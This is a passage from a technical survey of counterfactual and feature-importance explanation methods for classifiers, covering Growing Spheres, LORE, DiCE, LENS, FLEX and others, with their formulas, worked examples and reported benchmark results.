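$$c(x,e) = \lVert x-e \rVert_2 + \gamma \lVert x-e \rVert_0 \quad \text{such that } b(e) \neq b(x)$$

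where $b(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for $x$. The first term is the straight-line distance, with all features scaled to the same range. The second counts the features that changed, and $\gamma$ sets the price of each change. Minimising both terms together is difficult, so the algorithm deals with distance first and then with the number of changes:

1. Draw random points in a small ball around the instance and run the model on each.
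2. If any of them flips the prediction, halve the radius and draw again, until the ball contains no flips.
3. Draw points from a thin layer just outside the ball, then from the next layer, and so on until a flip appears. Keep the flip closest to the instance.
4. Put the feature that changed least back to its original value, then the one that changed second least, and so on. Stop when the next restoration would undo the flip.

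Shrinking the ball makes the search less likely to miss the nearest part of the boundary. The last step is necessary because a random point differs from the instance in every feature. With 58 features, even the best of 10,000 random directions typically moves any given feature by less than half the total distance. But the stopping rule is crude, because if the smallest change is essential, the algorithm stops at once and keeps all the larger changes, even unnecessary ones. The result may therefore fail the irreducibility test that SEDC's explanations must pass.

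Laugel and colleagues tested Growing Spheres on 39,644 articles from the news site Mashable. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, used 58 numerical features to predict whether an article had more than 1,400 shares. It predicted that "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders" would not be popular. Growing Spheres found that the prediction would flip if the least popular Mashable article it referred to had 2,016 more shares and the most popular articles with the same keywords had 913 more on average. Across 11,893 test articles, no explanation used more than 17 features, and 80% used nine or fewer.

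The method also found short explanations for a classifier that distinguished handwritten eights from nines. Changing at most 62 of an image's 784 pixels was enough to flip any prediction. Many of these pixels were at the bottom left, where closing the loop turns a 9 into an 8, but others had no obvious meaning. One altered 9 that the classifier called an 8 would still look like a 9 to most people, so it exposes a weakness in the classifier but isn't a plausible example of an 8. Laugel and colleagues accept such results because they want to explain the classifier, not the digits.

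### How LORE finds its rules

LIME draws its perturbed rows without regard to the model's predictions. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, instead use the predictions to guide the sampling. Their method, LORE, relies on a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a population of rows and keeps those with the highest scores. The algorithm runs once to find rows in the same class as the instance and once to find rows in the other class. The scores for a row $z$ are

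$$\mathrm{fitness}_{=}(z) = I_{b(z)=b(x)} + \bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr) - I_{z=x}$$

$$\mathrm{fitness}_{\neq}(z) = I_{b(z)\neq b(x)} + \bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr) - I_{z=x}$$

Each $I$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. Under the second formula, a row at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if the model puts it in the other class and 0.9 if it does not. The last term stops the algorithm from favoring the instance itself, which has a distance of zero.

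For a table with $m$ features, $h$ of them categorical, the distance is

$$d(x,z) = \frac{h}{m}\,\mathrm{SimpleMatch}(x,z) + \frac{m-h}{m}\,\mathrm{NormEuclid}(x,z)$$

The first part compares the categories, and the second is a normalised distance between the numbers.

Each run starts with 500 copies of the instance. In every generation, LORE selects the best rows, swaps the values of two features between some pairs of rows, and replaces some values with random draws from the feature's distribution. After ten generations, it fits a decision tree to the 1,000 rows from the two runs, using the model's predictions as labels.

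Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the next step with a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application the model refuses. In the tree, the clerk's row follows the path "age at most 25, job = clerk, income at most 900", which ends in "deny". This path is the *factual rule*. To find counterfactual rules, LORE counts the conditions that the clerk does not meet on each path that ends in "grant".

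| Path to "grant" | Unmet conditions | Count |
|---|---|---|
| age at most 25, job = clerk, income above 900 | income | 1 |
| age above 17 and at most 25, job = other | job | 1 |
| age above 25, income at most 1,500, job = other | age, job | 2 |
| age above 25, income above 1,500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE keeps the two paths with a count of 1. It can turn each path into a counterfactual example by changing the clerk's row as little as possible. One example has an income just above 900, and the other has a different job.

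The count doesn't reflect how hard a condition is to meet. Earning slightly more counts the same as changing jobs, and the income condition would still count as one if the threshold were 9,000. Growing Spheres would distinguish between those two raises because it measures distance.

### Thresholds in place of weights

Guidotti and colleagues show LORE's output next to LIME's for one row of a German credit dataset. LIME gave the loan's duration a weight of 0.11, meaning that a longer duration would, on average, have moved the prediction by 0.11 towards class 1. LORE's factual rule put the row in class 0 because the credit amount was above 836, the applicant owned a home, there were no other debtors, and the credit history was a "critical account". Each of its two counterfactual rules led to class 1 by changing one of these conditions and keeping the other three. One changed the credit amount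 to at most 836, and the other changed the credit history to "all paid back".

LIME's 0.11 for loan duration is measured in probability, so it doesn't show how much longer the loan would have to be to change the class, or whether any duration would be enough. The threshold of 836 is an amount of credit, so it shows which way the credit amount would have to move and how far. However, it doesn't measure how much the credit amount contributed to the prediction, and the two counterfactual rules aren't ranked by importance. The factual rule also implies that its conditions are sufficient, meaning the class would stay the same even if every feature outside the rule changed.

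Growing Spheres returns how much features must change to flip a prediction, which is easy to mistake for how important they are. For one article that the random forest predicted would be popular, the prediction would flip if an article it referred to had 3,557 fewer shares and its own text-subjectivity score were 0.03 lower. Because these changes are in different units, their sizes don't show which feature mattered more. Growing Spheres also returns a single point, whereas LORE's rules cover a range of values.

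*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) criticises LORE's rules as overcomplicated and inconsistent with SHAP values, and attributes both problems to the greedy way decision trees choose splits. The disagreement with SHAP isn't necessarily a fault. In Example 3 of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, SHAP gave zero weight to a feature that could reverse the decision by itself, and a tree might have found it. But trees can miss features too. If two features separate the classes equally well, a tree may split on one and leave the other out of the rules.

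### Does the tree match the model?

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME on the German credit, COMPAS and Adult (income) datasets. The table shows how often each surrogate agreed with the original model about the instance being explained. For LIME, they tried explanations with two to ten features and used the best result.

| Dataset | Model | LORE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | random forest | 0.925 | 0.880 |
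| German credit | neural network | 0.980 | 1.00 |
| German credit | support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.966 |
| COMPAS | random forest | 0.941 | 0.826 |
| COMPAS | neural network | 0.987 | 0.902 |
| COMPAS | support vector machine | 0.997 | 0.900 |
| Adult | random forest | 0.901 | 0.824 |
| Adult | neural network | 0.918 | 0.998 |
| Adult | support vector machine | 0.985 | 0.987 |

LORE did better in six of the nine cases, including all three random forests. LIME was clearly better only for the neural network on Adult.

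Agreement about one row is a minimal requirement. Guidotti and colleagues also found that LORE matched the models better than LIME across the neighbourhood, with less variation. LORE's trees had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.993 over all datasets and models. This score is inflated because it was measured on the same rows that LORE used to fit the trees. Fitting a tree locally still clearly helped, since LORE's trees scored 0.988 on the German credit data, while a single tree for the whole test set scored 0.571.

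The counterfactuals did much worse. When Guidotti and colleagues built rows from the counterfactual rules, the model agreed with the tree only 58.8% of the time. The tree predicts a flip for every such row, so about four in ten of the counterfactuals were invalid. The clerk, for example, might raise his income above 900 and still not get the loan. Four simpler ways of generating the neighbourhood gave even lower agreement, between 34.9% and 50.1%.

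To catch such errors, the later version of LORE, presented in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022), checks each counterfactual row with one query to the model and discards the row if the prediction doesn't change. Users can also specify features that must stay fixed, such as age or sex. This version generates several neighbourhoods, fits a tree to each, and merges the trees into one so that the rules vary less from run to run. An explanation takes more than five minutes on average.

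### Short texts

LORE's thresholds have no direct equivalent in a sentence, so Lampridis, State and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*, apply a similar idea to short texts by first turning them into numbers. Their method, xSPELLS, uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can compress a sentence into a list of numbers and turn such a list back into a sentence. The possible lists form the *latent space*. xSPELLS samples points around the instance in this space, decodes them into sentences, and runs the classifier on them. A decision tree fitted to the points then helps select sentences from both the same class as the instance and the other class. The user sees both groups and the most frequent words in each.

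The counterfactual sentences can be very different from the original. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) shows the output for the Amazon review "excellent sta for beginning french students", which a classifier had scored 0.99. The counterfactuals included "excellent piece of the sta and mediocre yoga program as well" and "worst shark move next book ever!" Words such as "mediocre" and "worst" give a hint about the classifier, but so many other words differ that nobody could tell which change caused the flip.

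*Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) points out that searching in a latent space does not guarantee that only a few parts of the input will change. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) found that the xSPELLS surrogate followed the classifier closely, but its explanations scored poorly on completeness and compactness. One reason is that the dimensions of a latent space do not correspond neatly to separate properties of the text.

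### Flips with no support in the data

Even a valid counterfactual can mislead. A model assigns a class to every possible row, including rows unlike any in its training data, where its predictions may be arbitrary. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) shows a random forest that predicts one class in a small region containing no training cases of that class. If a doctor received a counterfactual from such a region, it would not match any known kind of patient.

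They call a counterfactual $e$ *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a training case $a$ without crossing the decision boundary. The model must classify $a$ correctly and put it in the same class as $e$. Checking every point on a path is impossible with a black box, so they look for a chain of closely spaced points:

$$e = e_0, e_1, \ldots, e_N = a, \qquad d(e_i, e_{i+1}) < \varepsilon, \qquad b(e_i) = b(e) \text{ for every } i$$

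They sampled points around each test instance, as far out as the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class. They then checked whether a chain connected each flip among these points to the training data, widening the search where necessary. They counted an instance as at risk if at least one flip remained unconnected.

Next, for the instances where more than a quarter of the nearby flips were unjustified, they generated counterfactuals with Growing Spheres and with a version of LORE that returns single rows. The last two columns give the share of these counterfactuals that were justified.

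| Dataset and model | Instances at risk | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial data), random forest | 37% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93% | 100% |
| COMPAS, random forest | 81% | 94% | 98% |

These are the hardest instances, so the rates for all instances would probably be higher. Laugel and colleagues suggest that LORE did better because it minimises the number of changed features rather than the distance. Its counterfactuals can therefore lie farther from the instance, beyond the isolated pockets.

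Justification is a weaker requirement than plausibility. Logistic regression divides the inputs into two connected regions, so none of its counterfactuals are unjustified, even those with impossible values. Testing for justification also requires the training data, which Growing Spheres was designed to work without. An unjustified flip still shows how the model behaves, so a developer may find it useful, but an applicant should not plan around it.

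### Different starting points, different answers

Some methods, such as that of Wachter and colleagues, look for a counterfactual by improving a candidate in small steps. The search stops when no small step helps, which may happen at a *local minimum*, a solution better than those nearby but not the best overall. Two almost identical applicants can therefore get very different counterfactuals.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, show how a dishonest lender could exploit this. They trained neural networks for which the search finds counterfactuals that are equally hard for two groups to reach, but much easier for the favored group after a small, fixed shift to the input. In one example, adding half a year to a man's age before the search gives him a much easier route to a loan. An auditor who ran the search on the true ages would find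 similar demands on men and women.

They achieved the largest effect with a network that predicted violent crime in US communities from 99 features. With the method of Wachter and colleagues, the average distance to a counterfactual was 35.7 for majority-black communities and 35.3 for the others. The shift cut the distance for the others to 1.8, a twentyfold reduction. It totalled only 0.8 standard deviations across all the features, and the manipulated network was almost as accurate as a normal one (80.9% against 81.2%). For three other search methods, the reductions on these data ranged from 2.3-fold to 4.5-fold. On German credit data they were about twofold.

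Slack and colleagues trained the networks to behave like this, so the results don't show that ordinary models are equally unstable. Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the effect to 1.2-fold, but the network trained for that test was only 75.3% accurate. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also helped. Slack and colleagues did not test Growing Spheres or LORE. Growing Spheres samples in every direction, so a local minimum would not trap it in the same way, though its answer can vary with the random draws.

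A counterfactual can also become wrong without any manipulation. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe an applicant who raises her income by the recommended 10,000, then finds that the lender has changed its model. If the lender retrains the model on the same data, counterfactuals that resemble real cases are more likely to remain valid.

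### Plausible and guaranteed counterfactuals

In *P2CE* (2026), de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo explain that removing unrealistic counterfactuals at the end of a search is not enough, because the search may already have rejected a realistic candidate in favour of an unrealistic one that required a smaller change. Their algorithm, P²CE, therefore tests candidates for plausibility during the search. It uses an isolation forest, a model that identifies unusual rows by how few splits it takes to separate them from the rest of the data.

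P²CE searches a grid of possible values for each feature. It can compare candidates by the average size of their numerical changes, the largest single change and the number of features changed. It returns the *Pareto-optimal* candidates, those that no other plausible candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on another. For example, an applicant might have to choose between a large increase in income and smaller changes to both income and debt.

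With ten values for each of ten features, the grid has ten billion rows. Like LIME-C, P²CE uses feature importances to help find counterfactuals. It rules out parts of the grid using SHAP values, which add up to the prediction. Once the algorithm has fixed some features, it adds the highest contribution each remaining feature could make. If the total is still too low for approval, it skips that part of the grid. These highest contributions are estimates, and an estimate that is too low could exclude a valid counterfactual. In tests on three datasets, de Oliveira and colleagues got better solutions in less time with P²CE than with related methods.

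P²CE still returns individual rows, which leaves open whether the flip would survive if something else changed as well. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, address this by specifying which features have to stay the same. Their explanation has a set $S$ of features to change, with new values $y$, and a set $K$ of features to keep. It guarantees that, for every possible row $z$,

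$$\text{if } z_i = y_i \text{ for all } i \in S \text{ and } z_j = x_j \text{ for all } j \in K, \text{ then } b(z) \neq b(x)$$

All other features can take any value.

One of their examples is a model with three features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the first two features are both 1 or if the third is 1. For the instance (1, 0, 0), the output is 0. Changing the third feature flips the prediction whatever the other two are, so $K$ is empty. Changing the second feature works only if the first stays at 1, so $K$ contains the first feature. A method that returns single points would give (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which look equally good. An explanation that included $K$ could have helped the mortgage applicant who changed jobs by listing time in the job as something to keep.

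The guarantee comes from solvers that analyse the model's internal structure, so the method doesn't work on a black box. Ignatiev and colleagues applied it to ensembles of decision trees and to neural networks, and found that its explanations generally changed no more features than those of popular methods that return single points. They note that a region taken from a surrogate, as in LORE, offers no guarantee about the original model. But LORE gives ranges, such as an income above 900. The formal definition sets each changed feature to one exact value, so a guarantee of approval at an income of 950 would not by itself extend to an income of 1,000.

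## Testing importance rankings with diverse counterfactuals: DiCE

Growing Spheres returns a single counterfactual for each instance, which is of little use to an applicant who cannot make the changes in it. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches for several and favors sets of counterfactuals that differ from one another. Users can also restrict which features the search may change. Researchers have used this option to test the rankings from LIME and SHAP, by checking whether changing only a top-ranked feature can flip the prediction and whether changing only the other features can.

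### How DiCE chooses a set

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the objective of Wachter and colleagues from one altered row to a set of $k$ rows:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\ldots,c_k}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(c_i),y'\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K)$$

The first two terms average the loss and the distance over the set. The last term measures how much the rows differ from one another and is subtracted because more diversity is better. After trying different weights, the researchers settled on $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$.

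Squared loss keeps falling until the model's output reaches the target of 1, so it encourages larger changes than a flip requires. DiCE uses a hinge loss instead:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - z\,\mathrm{logit}(f(c))\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the desired class is 1, and −1 if it is 0. The logit is the model's output before it is converted to a probability. When the desired class is 1, the loss reaches zero at a logit of 1, which is a probability of about 0.73, and stays at zero for higher probabilities.

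For numerical features, the distance is the average change after dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation. For categorical features, it is the share that changed. Getting a doctorate therefore adds the same distance as changing any other category, although Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that earning a new degree is much harder than making most other changes. Users can set their own weights, limit a feature's range or hold it fixed.

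The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix with entries $K_{ij} = 1/(1+d(c_i,c_j))$. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$ from each other, it comes to

$$\det(K) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

The determinant is 0 for two identical rows, 0.75 for two rows at a distance of 1, and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so separating duplicates increases it much more than moving different rows further apart. In a larger set, a single pair of identical rows makes the determinant zero, however different the other rows are.

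DiCE starts from random rows and improves them all together by following the model's gradients for up to 5,000 steps. An optional last step restores the original values of numerical features that changed only slightly, as long as the prediction stays flipped. For models without gradients, such as random forests, the DiCE software library offers other searches. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, a 2022 comparison of search algorithms, lists these as random sampling, a lookup among the training rows and a genetic algorithm.

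A diverse set of counterfactuals should make it more likely that at least one is feasible for a particular person. Studies of search engines and recommendation systems had found that people benefit from varied results, and Mothilal and colleagues hypothesize that the same is true for counterfactuals.

One of their examples is a single woman of 22 who finished high school and works 45 hours a week in a service job. The model predicts that she earns no more than $50,000. DiCE found four ways to flip the prediction:

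| | Changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | master's degree, age 65, married, male |
| 2 | doctorate, self-employed, age 34 |
| 3 | 33 hours a week, white-collar job, age 47, married |
| 4 | 57 hours a week, professional school, married |

The first counterfactual is useless as advice, but it could alert a developer that the model uses sex. Three of the four include marriage, probably because married people in the data earn more, but getting married would not raise her salary. Mothilal and colleagues suggest removing counterfactuals that break known causal rules, such as one that gives a person a higher degree and a lower age.

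They tested DiCE on 500 instances from each of four datasets, and nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct. Repeating a search for single counterfactuals from random starting points was less reliable, and when they requested ten counterfactuals on COMPAS, most of its results were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's counterfactuals lay further from the original instance because they were more diverse.

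Mothilal and colleagues also tested how well a few counterfactuals describe the model's behavior near the instance being explained. They built a classifier from only that instance and at most ten counterfactuals, which gave each new point the class of the closest example. It matched the original model about as well as LIME's linear surrogate, which used 5,000 samples. The classifier stands in for a person who extrapolates consistently from the examples, so the result is not evidence of how well real readers would predict the model.

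DiCE is still a common starting point. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) adopts its definition of a diverse set.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

To unify the two kinds of explanation, Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma borrow from the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of a particular event, in this case a prediction. A feature's value is a *but-for cause* of the prediction if changing that value alone would change the prediction. It is an *actual cause*, a weaker condition, if changing it would change the prediction after some other features had taken different values.

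Take a model with three features, each 0 or 1, which predicts 1 if

$$0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \geq 0.5$$

When all three features are 1, the score is 0.6. Changing $x_1$ to 0 lowers it to 0.2 and flips the prediction, so $x_1$ is a but-for cause. Changing only $x_2$ to 0 lowers the score to 0.5, which still meets the threshold. But if $x_3$ were 0, changing $x_2$ would flip the prediction, so $x_2$ is an actual cause. None of the three is sufficient, because no feature alone can bring the score to 0.5.

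Since few features of a real model are strictly necessary or sufficient, Mothilal and Tan define both as probabilities. Suppose feature $j$ has the value $a$, the other features have the values $b$, and the prediction is $y^*$. Then

$$\text{necessity: } \alpha = \Pr\bigl(f(a', b) \neq y^*\bigr) \qquad \text{sufficiency: } \beta = \Pr\bigl(f(a, b') = y^*\bigr)$$

where $a'$ is an alternative value for feature $j$ and $b'$ stands for alternative values of all the others. Necessity is the chance that changing only this feature flips the prediction. Sufficiency is the chance that the prediction survives when this feature stays fixed and the others vary. According to Mothilal and Tan, counterfactual methods are mainly about necessity, and LIME and SHAP are mainly about sufficiency.

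They illustrate the difference with a model of two continuous features between 0 and 1, which predicts 1 if $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5$. For the instance (1, 1), the score is 0.55. Changing $x_1$ alone flips the prediction if the new value is below 0.89, and changing $x_2$ alone flips it if the new value is below 0.5. If all values are equally likely, the necessity of $x_1$ is 0.89 and that of $x_2$ is 0.50.

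With $x_1$ fixed at 1, the prediction stays the same as long as $x_2$ is at least 0.5, so the sufficiency of $x_1$ is 0.50. With $x_2$ fixed at 1, the prediction stays the same only if $x_1$ is at least 0.89, so the sufficiency of $x_2$ is 0.11. The table compares these values with the scores that Mothilal and Tan obtained from LIME, SHAP and DiCE.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.89 | 0.50 |
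| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, medians as baseline values | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, training data as baseline values | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Share of DiCE counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |

SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of zero only because of the choice of baseline. The baseline is the median of each feature, about 0.5, and with $x_1$ at 1 and $x_2$ at 0.5 the model's score is exactly 0.5, which still meets the threshold. If both baseline values were 0.49, the prediction would be 1 only with both features present, and SHAP would give each a score of 0.5.

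The other SHAP row shows that Shapley values reflect necessity as well as sufficiency. When $x_1$ joins first, the chance of a prediction of 1 rises from 0.03 to 0.50, a gain of 0.47. When it joins last, the chance rises from 0.11 to 1, a gain of 0.89, which equals the necessity of $x_1$. The two gains average 0.68, close to the 0.69 in the table.

With two features, necessity thus makes up half of the average. With $d$ features, a given feature joins last in one of every $d$ orders, so its necessity has a weight of 1/20 with twenty features. SHAP should therefore agree less with counterfactuals as the number of features grows.

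### Testing the top-ranked features

Mothilal and Tan used three datasets: Adult-Income and LendingClub, with 8 features each, and German-Credit, with 20. For 200 instances from each dataset, they ranked the features with LIME and SHAP, then requested between one and eight counterfactuals from both DiCE and a restarted version of the search by Wachter and colleagues.

To measure the necessity of a feature, they let the search change only that feature. The score is the number of distinct valid counterfactuals found, divided by the number requested. To measure sufficiency, they fixed the feature and let all the others change:

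$$\text{sufficiency} = \text{share found with all features free} - \text{share found with feature } j \text{ fixed}$$

A feature's sufficiency would be 100% if fixing it made every flip impossible, and zero if the search found flips just as often with the feature fixed.

In German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. When the search could change all features outside the top three, it found almost 100% of the requested counterfactuals. Adult-Income showed a similar but weaker pattern. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, so the rankings were still informative. The exception was the second feature in LIME's ranking for Adult-Income, usually education.

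Sufficiency was near zero in both datasets. When Mothilal and Tan fixed any one of the top three features, DiCE could still find nearly all the counterfactuals by changing other features. Fixing all three together made little difference.

LendingClub was different because one of its features is the loan grade, which the company calculates from the credit score and other factors. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of the instances and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. But its score fell quickly as the number of counterfactuals requested went up, and when DiCE had to find more than four, the features outside the top three scored higher. Even on this dataset, the sufficiency of the top feature stayed below 20% with DiCE. The restarted search gave higher values, but only because it often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals.

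Mothilal and Tan conclude that highly ranked features are often "neither necessary nor sufficient". Part of this result comes from how they count. A feature with two possible values has only one alternative, so changing it alone can produce only one distinct counterfactual. The loan grade has seven levels and therefore at most six alternatives. The highest possible necessity scores are:

| Possible values of the feature | 1 requested | 4 requested | 8 requested |
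|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

A binary feature that flips every prediction by itself would still score only 12.5% when the researchers request eight counterfactuals. Such limits are hard to avoid in German-Credit, where fifteen of the twenty features are categorical. The drop in loan grade's score doesn't mean that the grade matters less.

The comparison with "the rest" is also uneven, since in German-Credit it sets one feature against seventeen. The seventeen can be changed in far more combinations, so they might well yield more counterfactuals even if each was less important. Mothilal and Tan also let the top three features change together, which raised the necessity scores, but the scores stayed below 100% when they requested more than one counterfactual. A fairer test would compare the top three with three lower-ranked features.

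The search can also bias the measurements, because it looks for flips, while the definitions depend on how common flips are. In the two-feature model above, DiCE could fix $x_1$ at 1 and produce eight counterfactuals by setting $x_2$ to eight different values below 0.5. The measured sufficiency of $x_1$ would then be zero, although its actual sufficiency is 0.50. With nineteen other features free to change, as in German-Credit, a feature could preserve the prediction in 95% of cases and still score zero.

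The results for a single counterfactual are more convincing, because the limit on distinct values has no effect there. In German-Credit, changing one top-ranked feature failed to flip the prediction for at least half of the instances. An applicant shown only the top-ranked feature would often be unable to reverse the decision by changing it alone. The sufficiency results support the narrower conclusion that keeping a top feature fixed does not guarantee the prediction.

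### Hospital admissions

Mothilal and Tan repeated the study with a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. The network uses 222 features: 200 possible complaints (each present or absent), 13 triage measures and 9 demographic details. The importance scores from LIME and SHAP, which agreed well on the smaller datasets, were almost uncorrelated here.

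Rank 1 is the most important, so a larger average rank means a less important feature. SHAP ranked the medical complaints as less important than LIME did. When Mothilal and Tan ranked features by how often DiCE changed them, the triage and demographic features had average ranks below 80. LIME ranked those features as less important. Someone who used only LIME might conclude that the model relied mainly on medical complaints and overlook its use of details such as race or insurance status.

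SHAP probably scored complaints low because Mothilal and Tan used the median of each feature as its baseline value. Any given complaint is absent in most patients, so its median is "absent". For a patient without chest pain, replacing the value with the baseline changes nothing, and the SHAP value has to be zero. But DiCE can add a complaint that the patient doesn't have. Mothilal and Tan also gave tied features the largest rank number in the tie, which pushed SHAP's many zeros towards the bottom of the list. They acknowledge that their choice of baseline may have put SHAP at a disadvantage.

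Changing the feature LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. In about 26% of cases, the third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the triage nurse's rating of urgency. DiCE's change frequencies put this index in the top ten for more than 60% of the patients. Part of the index's advantage may again be that it can be changed in more ways, since it has several levels and each complaint has only two.

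### Measuring sets of features

Testing features one at a time misses predictions that depend on combinations. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, therefore measure sets. For a condition $c$, such as "these three words keep their original values", they define

$$\text{sufficiency} = \Pr(f(z) = y \mid c \text{ holds}) \qquad \text{necessity} = \Pr(c \text{ holds} \mid f(z) = y)$$

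where $z$ is drawn from a chosen set of perturbed examples. Necessity has a different meaning here. It is the share of examples with the outcome $y$ that satisfy the condition, and it would be low if many other routes led to the same outcome.

They prove that the quantity SHAP calculates for each subset of features is a measure of sufficiency, so a Shapley value is the average sufficiency that a feature adds. This is compatible with the calculation above, because the sufficiency that $x_1$ adds when it joins last is also the chance that changing only $x_1$ flips the prediction.

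Their program, LENS, lists the smallest sets of features that preserve or flip a prediction with at least a chosen probability. They tested it on a sentiment classifier that wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough to preserve the positive label, and replacing any one of them flipped it. The researchers used "plate" as the baseline replacement because the classifier labelled the usual token for unknown words positive.

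On the German credit data, Watson and colleagues compared SHAP's top features with LENS sets of the same size, from one feature to nine. The LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size, as expected, since the researchers chose the best LENS set of each size by that measure. But the result shows that the top-ranked features need not form the best group.

They also compared LENS with DiCE on 50 people from the Adult data. For most of them, LENS proposed less demanding changes. The two methods also define diversity differently. DiCE may return "age 91 and retired" and "age 44 and a teacher" as separate counterfactuals, whereas LENS would treat both as changes to age and occupation and return only the least demanding one. LENS must search every subset of features, so it is practical only for inputs with few features. To apply it to spam emails, the researchers first reduced each email to about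 ten components, such as the sender and the subject line.

Choosing between the two properties can change which features look important. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set as sufficient if fixing it keeps the model's average output close to the original prediction. The set is necessary if randomising it brings the output close to the model's overall average. This is again different from a flip, since the output could approach the average without crossing the decision boundary. The method looks for a small set $S$ that minimises

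$$w\,\Delta_{\mathrm{suf}}(S) + (1-w)\,\Delta_{\mathrm{nec}}(S)$$

where each $\Delta$ measures how far the set falls short, and $w$ is between 0 and 1. For a model of income with ten features, the best set of three kept changing as $w$ rose.

For example, on brain scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient sets marked one or two of them, because those were enough for the model to detect bleeding. The necessary sets included at least part of every haemorrhage, since any that remained visible could still support the prediction. On 20 such scans, popular importance methods, including a version of SHAP, often found sufficient sets but never necessary ones.

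This seems to contradict Mothilal and Tan, who found almost no sufficiency in top-ranked features, but the brain-scan study used a much easier test. It fixed whole regions of an image and looked at the average output. Mothilal and Tan fixed at most three features and counted them as insufficient if a search could find changes to the other features that flipped the prediction.

### Turning flips back into importances

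Counterfactuals can also produce their own feature ranking. Mothilal and Tan score each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals in a DiCE set in which it changes, and call this score DiCE-FA. A feature that changes in six out of eight counterfactuals gets 0.75. They average the scores over sets of different sizes.

On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE-FA and the scores from LIME or SHAP was below 0.25, and sometimes negative. For 98% of the instances, the two features that DiCE changed most often were the number of existing credits and the number of dependants, which LIME on average ranked 13th and 18th. The restarted search most often changed the credit amount. Because DiCE put the same two features first for almost everyone, and the other search algorithm put a different one first, the ranking probably reflects the search as well as the model. However, changing the weight on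 diversity had little effect on the scores, which had correlations above 0.96 across settings.

Counting changes also ignores their size. In the two-feature model, the shortest route to the boundary lowers $x_1$ by 0.106 and $x_2$ by only 0.024, but both changes count equally. This helps explain why DiCE-FA gave the two features nearly identical scores.

Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, deal with part of this problem by ignoring changes to a continuous feature below a chosen share of its range. They also calculate change frequencies for small groups of similar instances as well as for whole datasets. In one of their tests, a random forest decided on loans. They generated ten counterfactuals for each of 200 refused applications and compared the frequencies with SHAP's importances:

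| Feature | Change frequency (mean ± standard deviation) | FLEX rank | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 0.76 ± 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Loan term | 0.20 ± 0.18 | 2 | 2 |
| Loan amount | 0.16 ± 0.19 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of dependants | 0.08 ± 0.10 | 4 (tied) | 9 |
| Annual income | 0.06 ± 0.11 | 7 | 4 |
| Value of residential assets | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 10 | 6 |

The two methods agree on the top three features, but not on income or dependants. The rank correlation over all eleven features is about 0.75, and it is about 0.77 for the other dataset, on the severity of traffic accidents in Addis Ababa. When the threshold for counting a feature as changed was higher, the credit score counted much less often, so many applicants needed only a modest improvement in it, which SHAP's ranking does not show.

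The standard deviations are better understood as showing how much applicants differ than as a measure of uncertainty, which is how Keshtmand and colleagues present them. The average of 0.76 is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 0.02 for 200 applications, but the value for any one application can be far from it.

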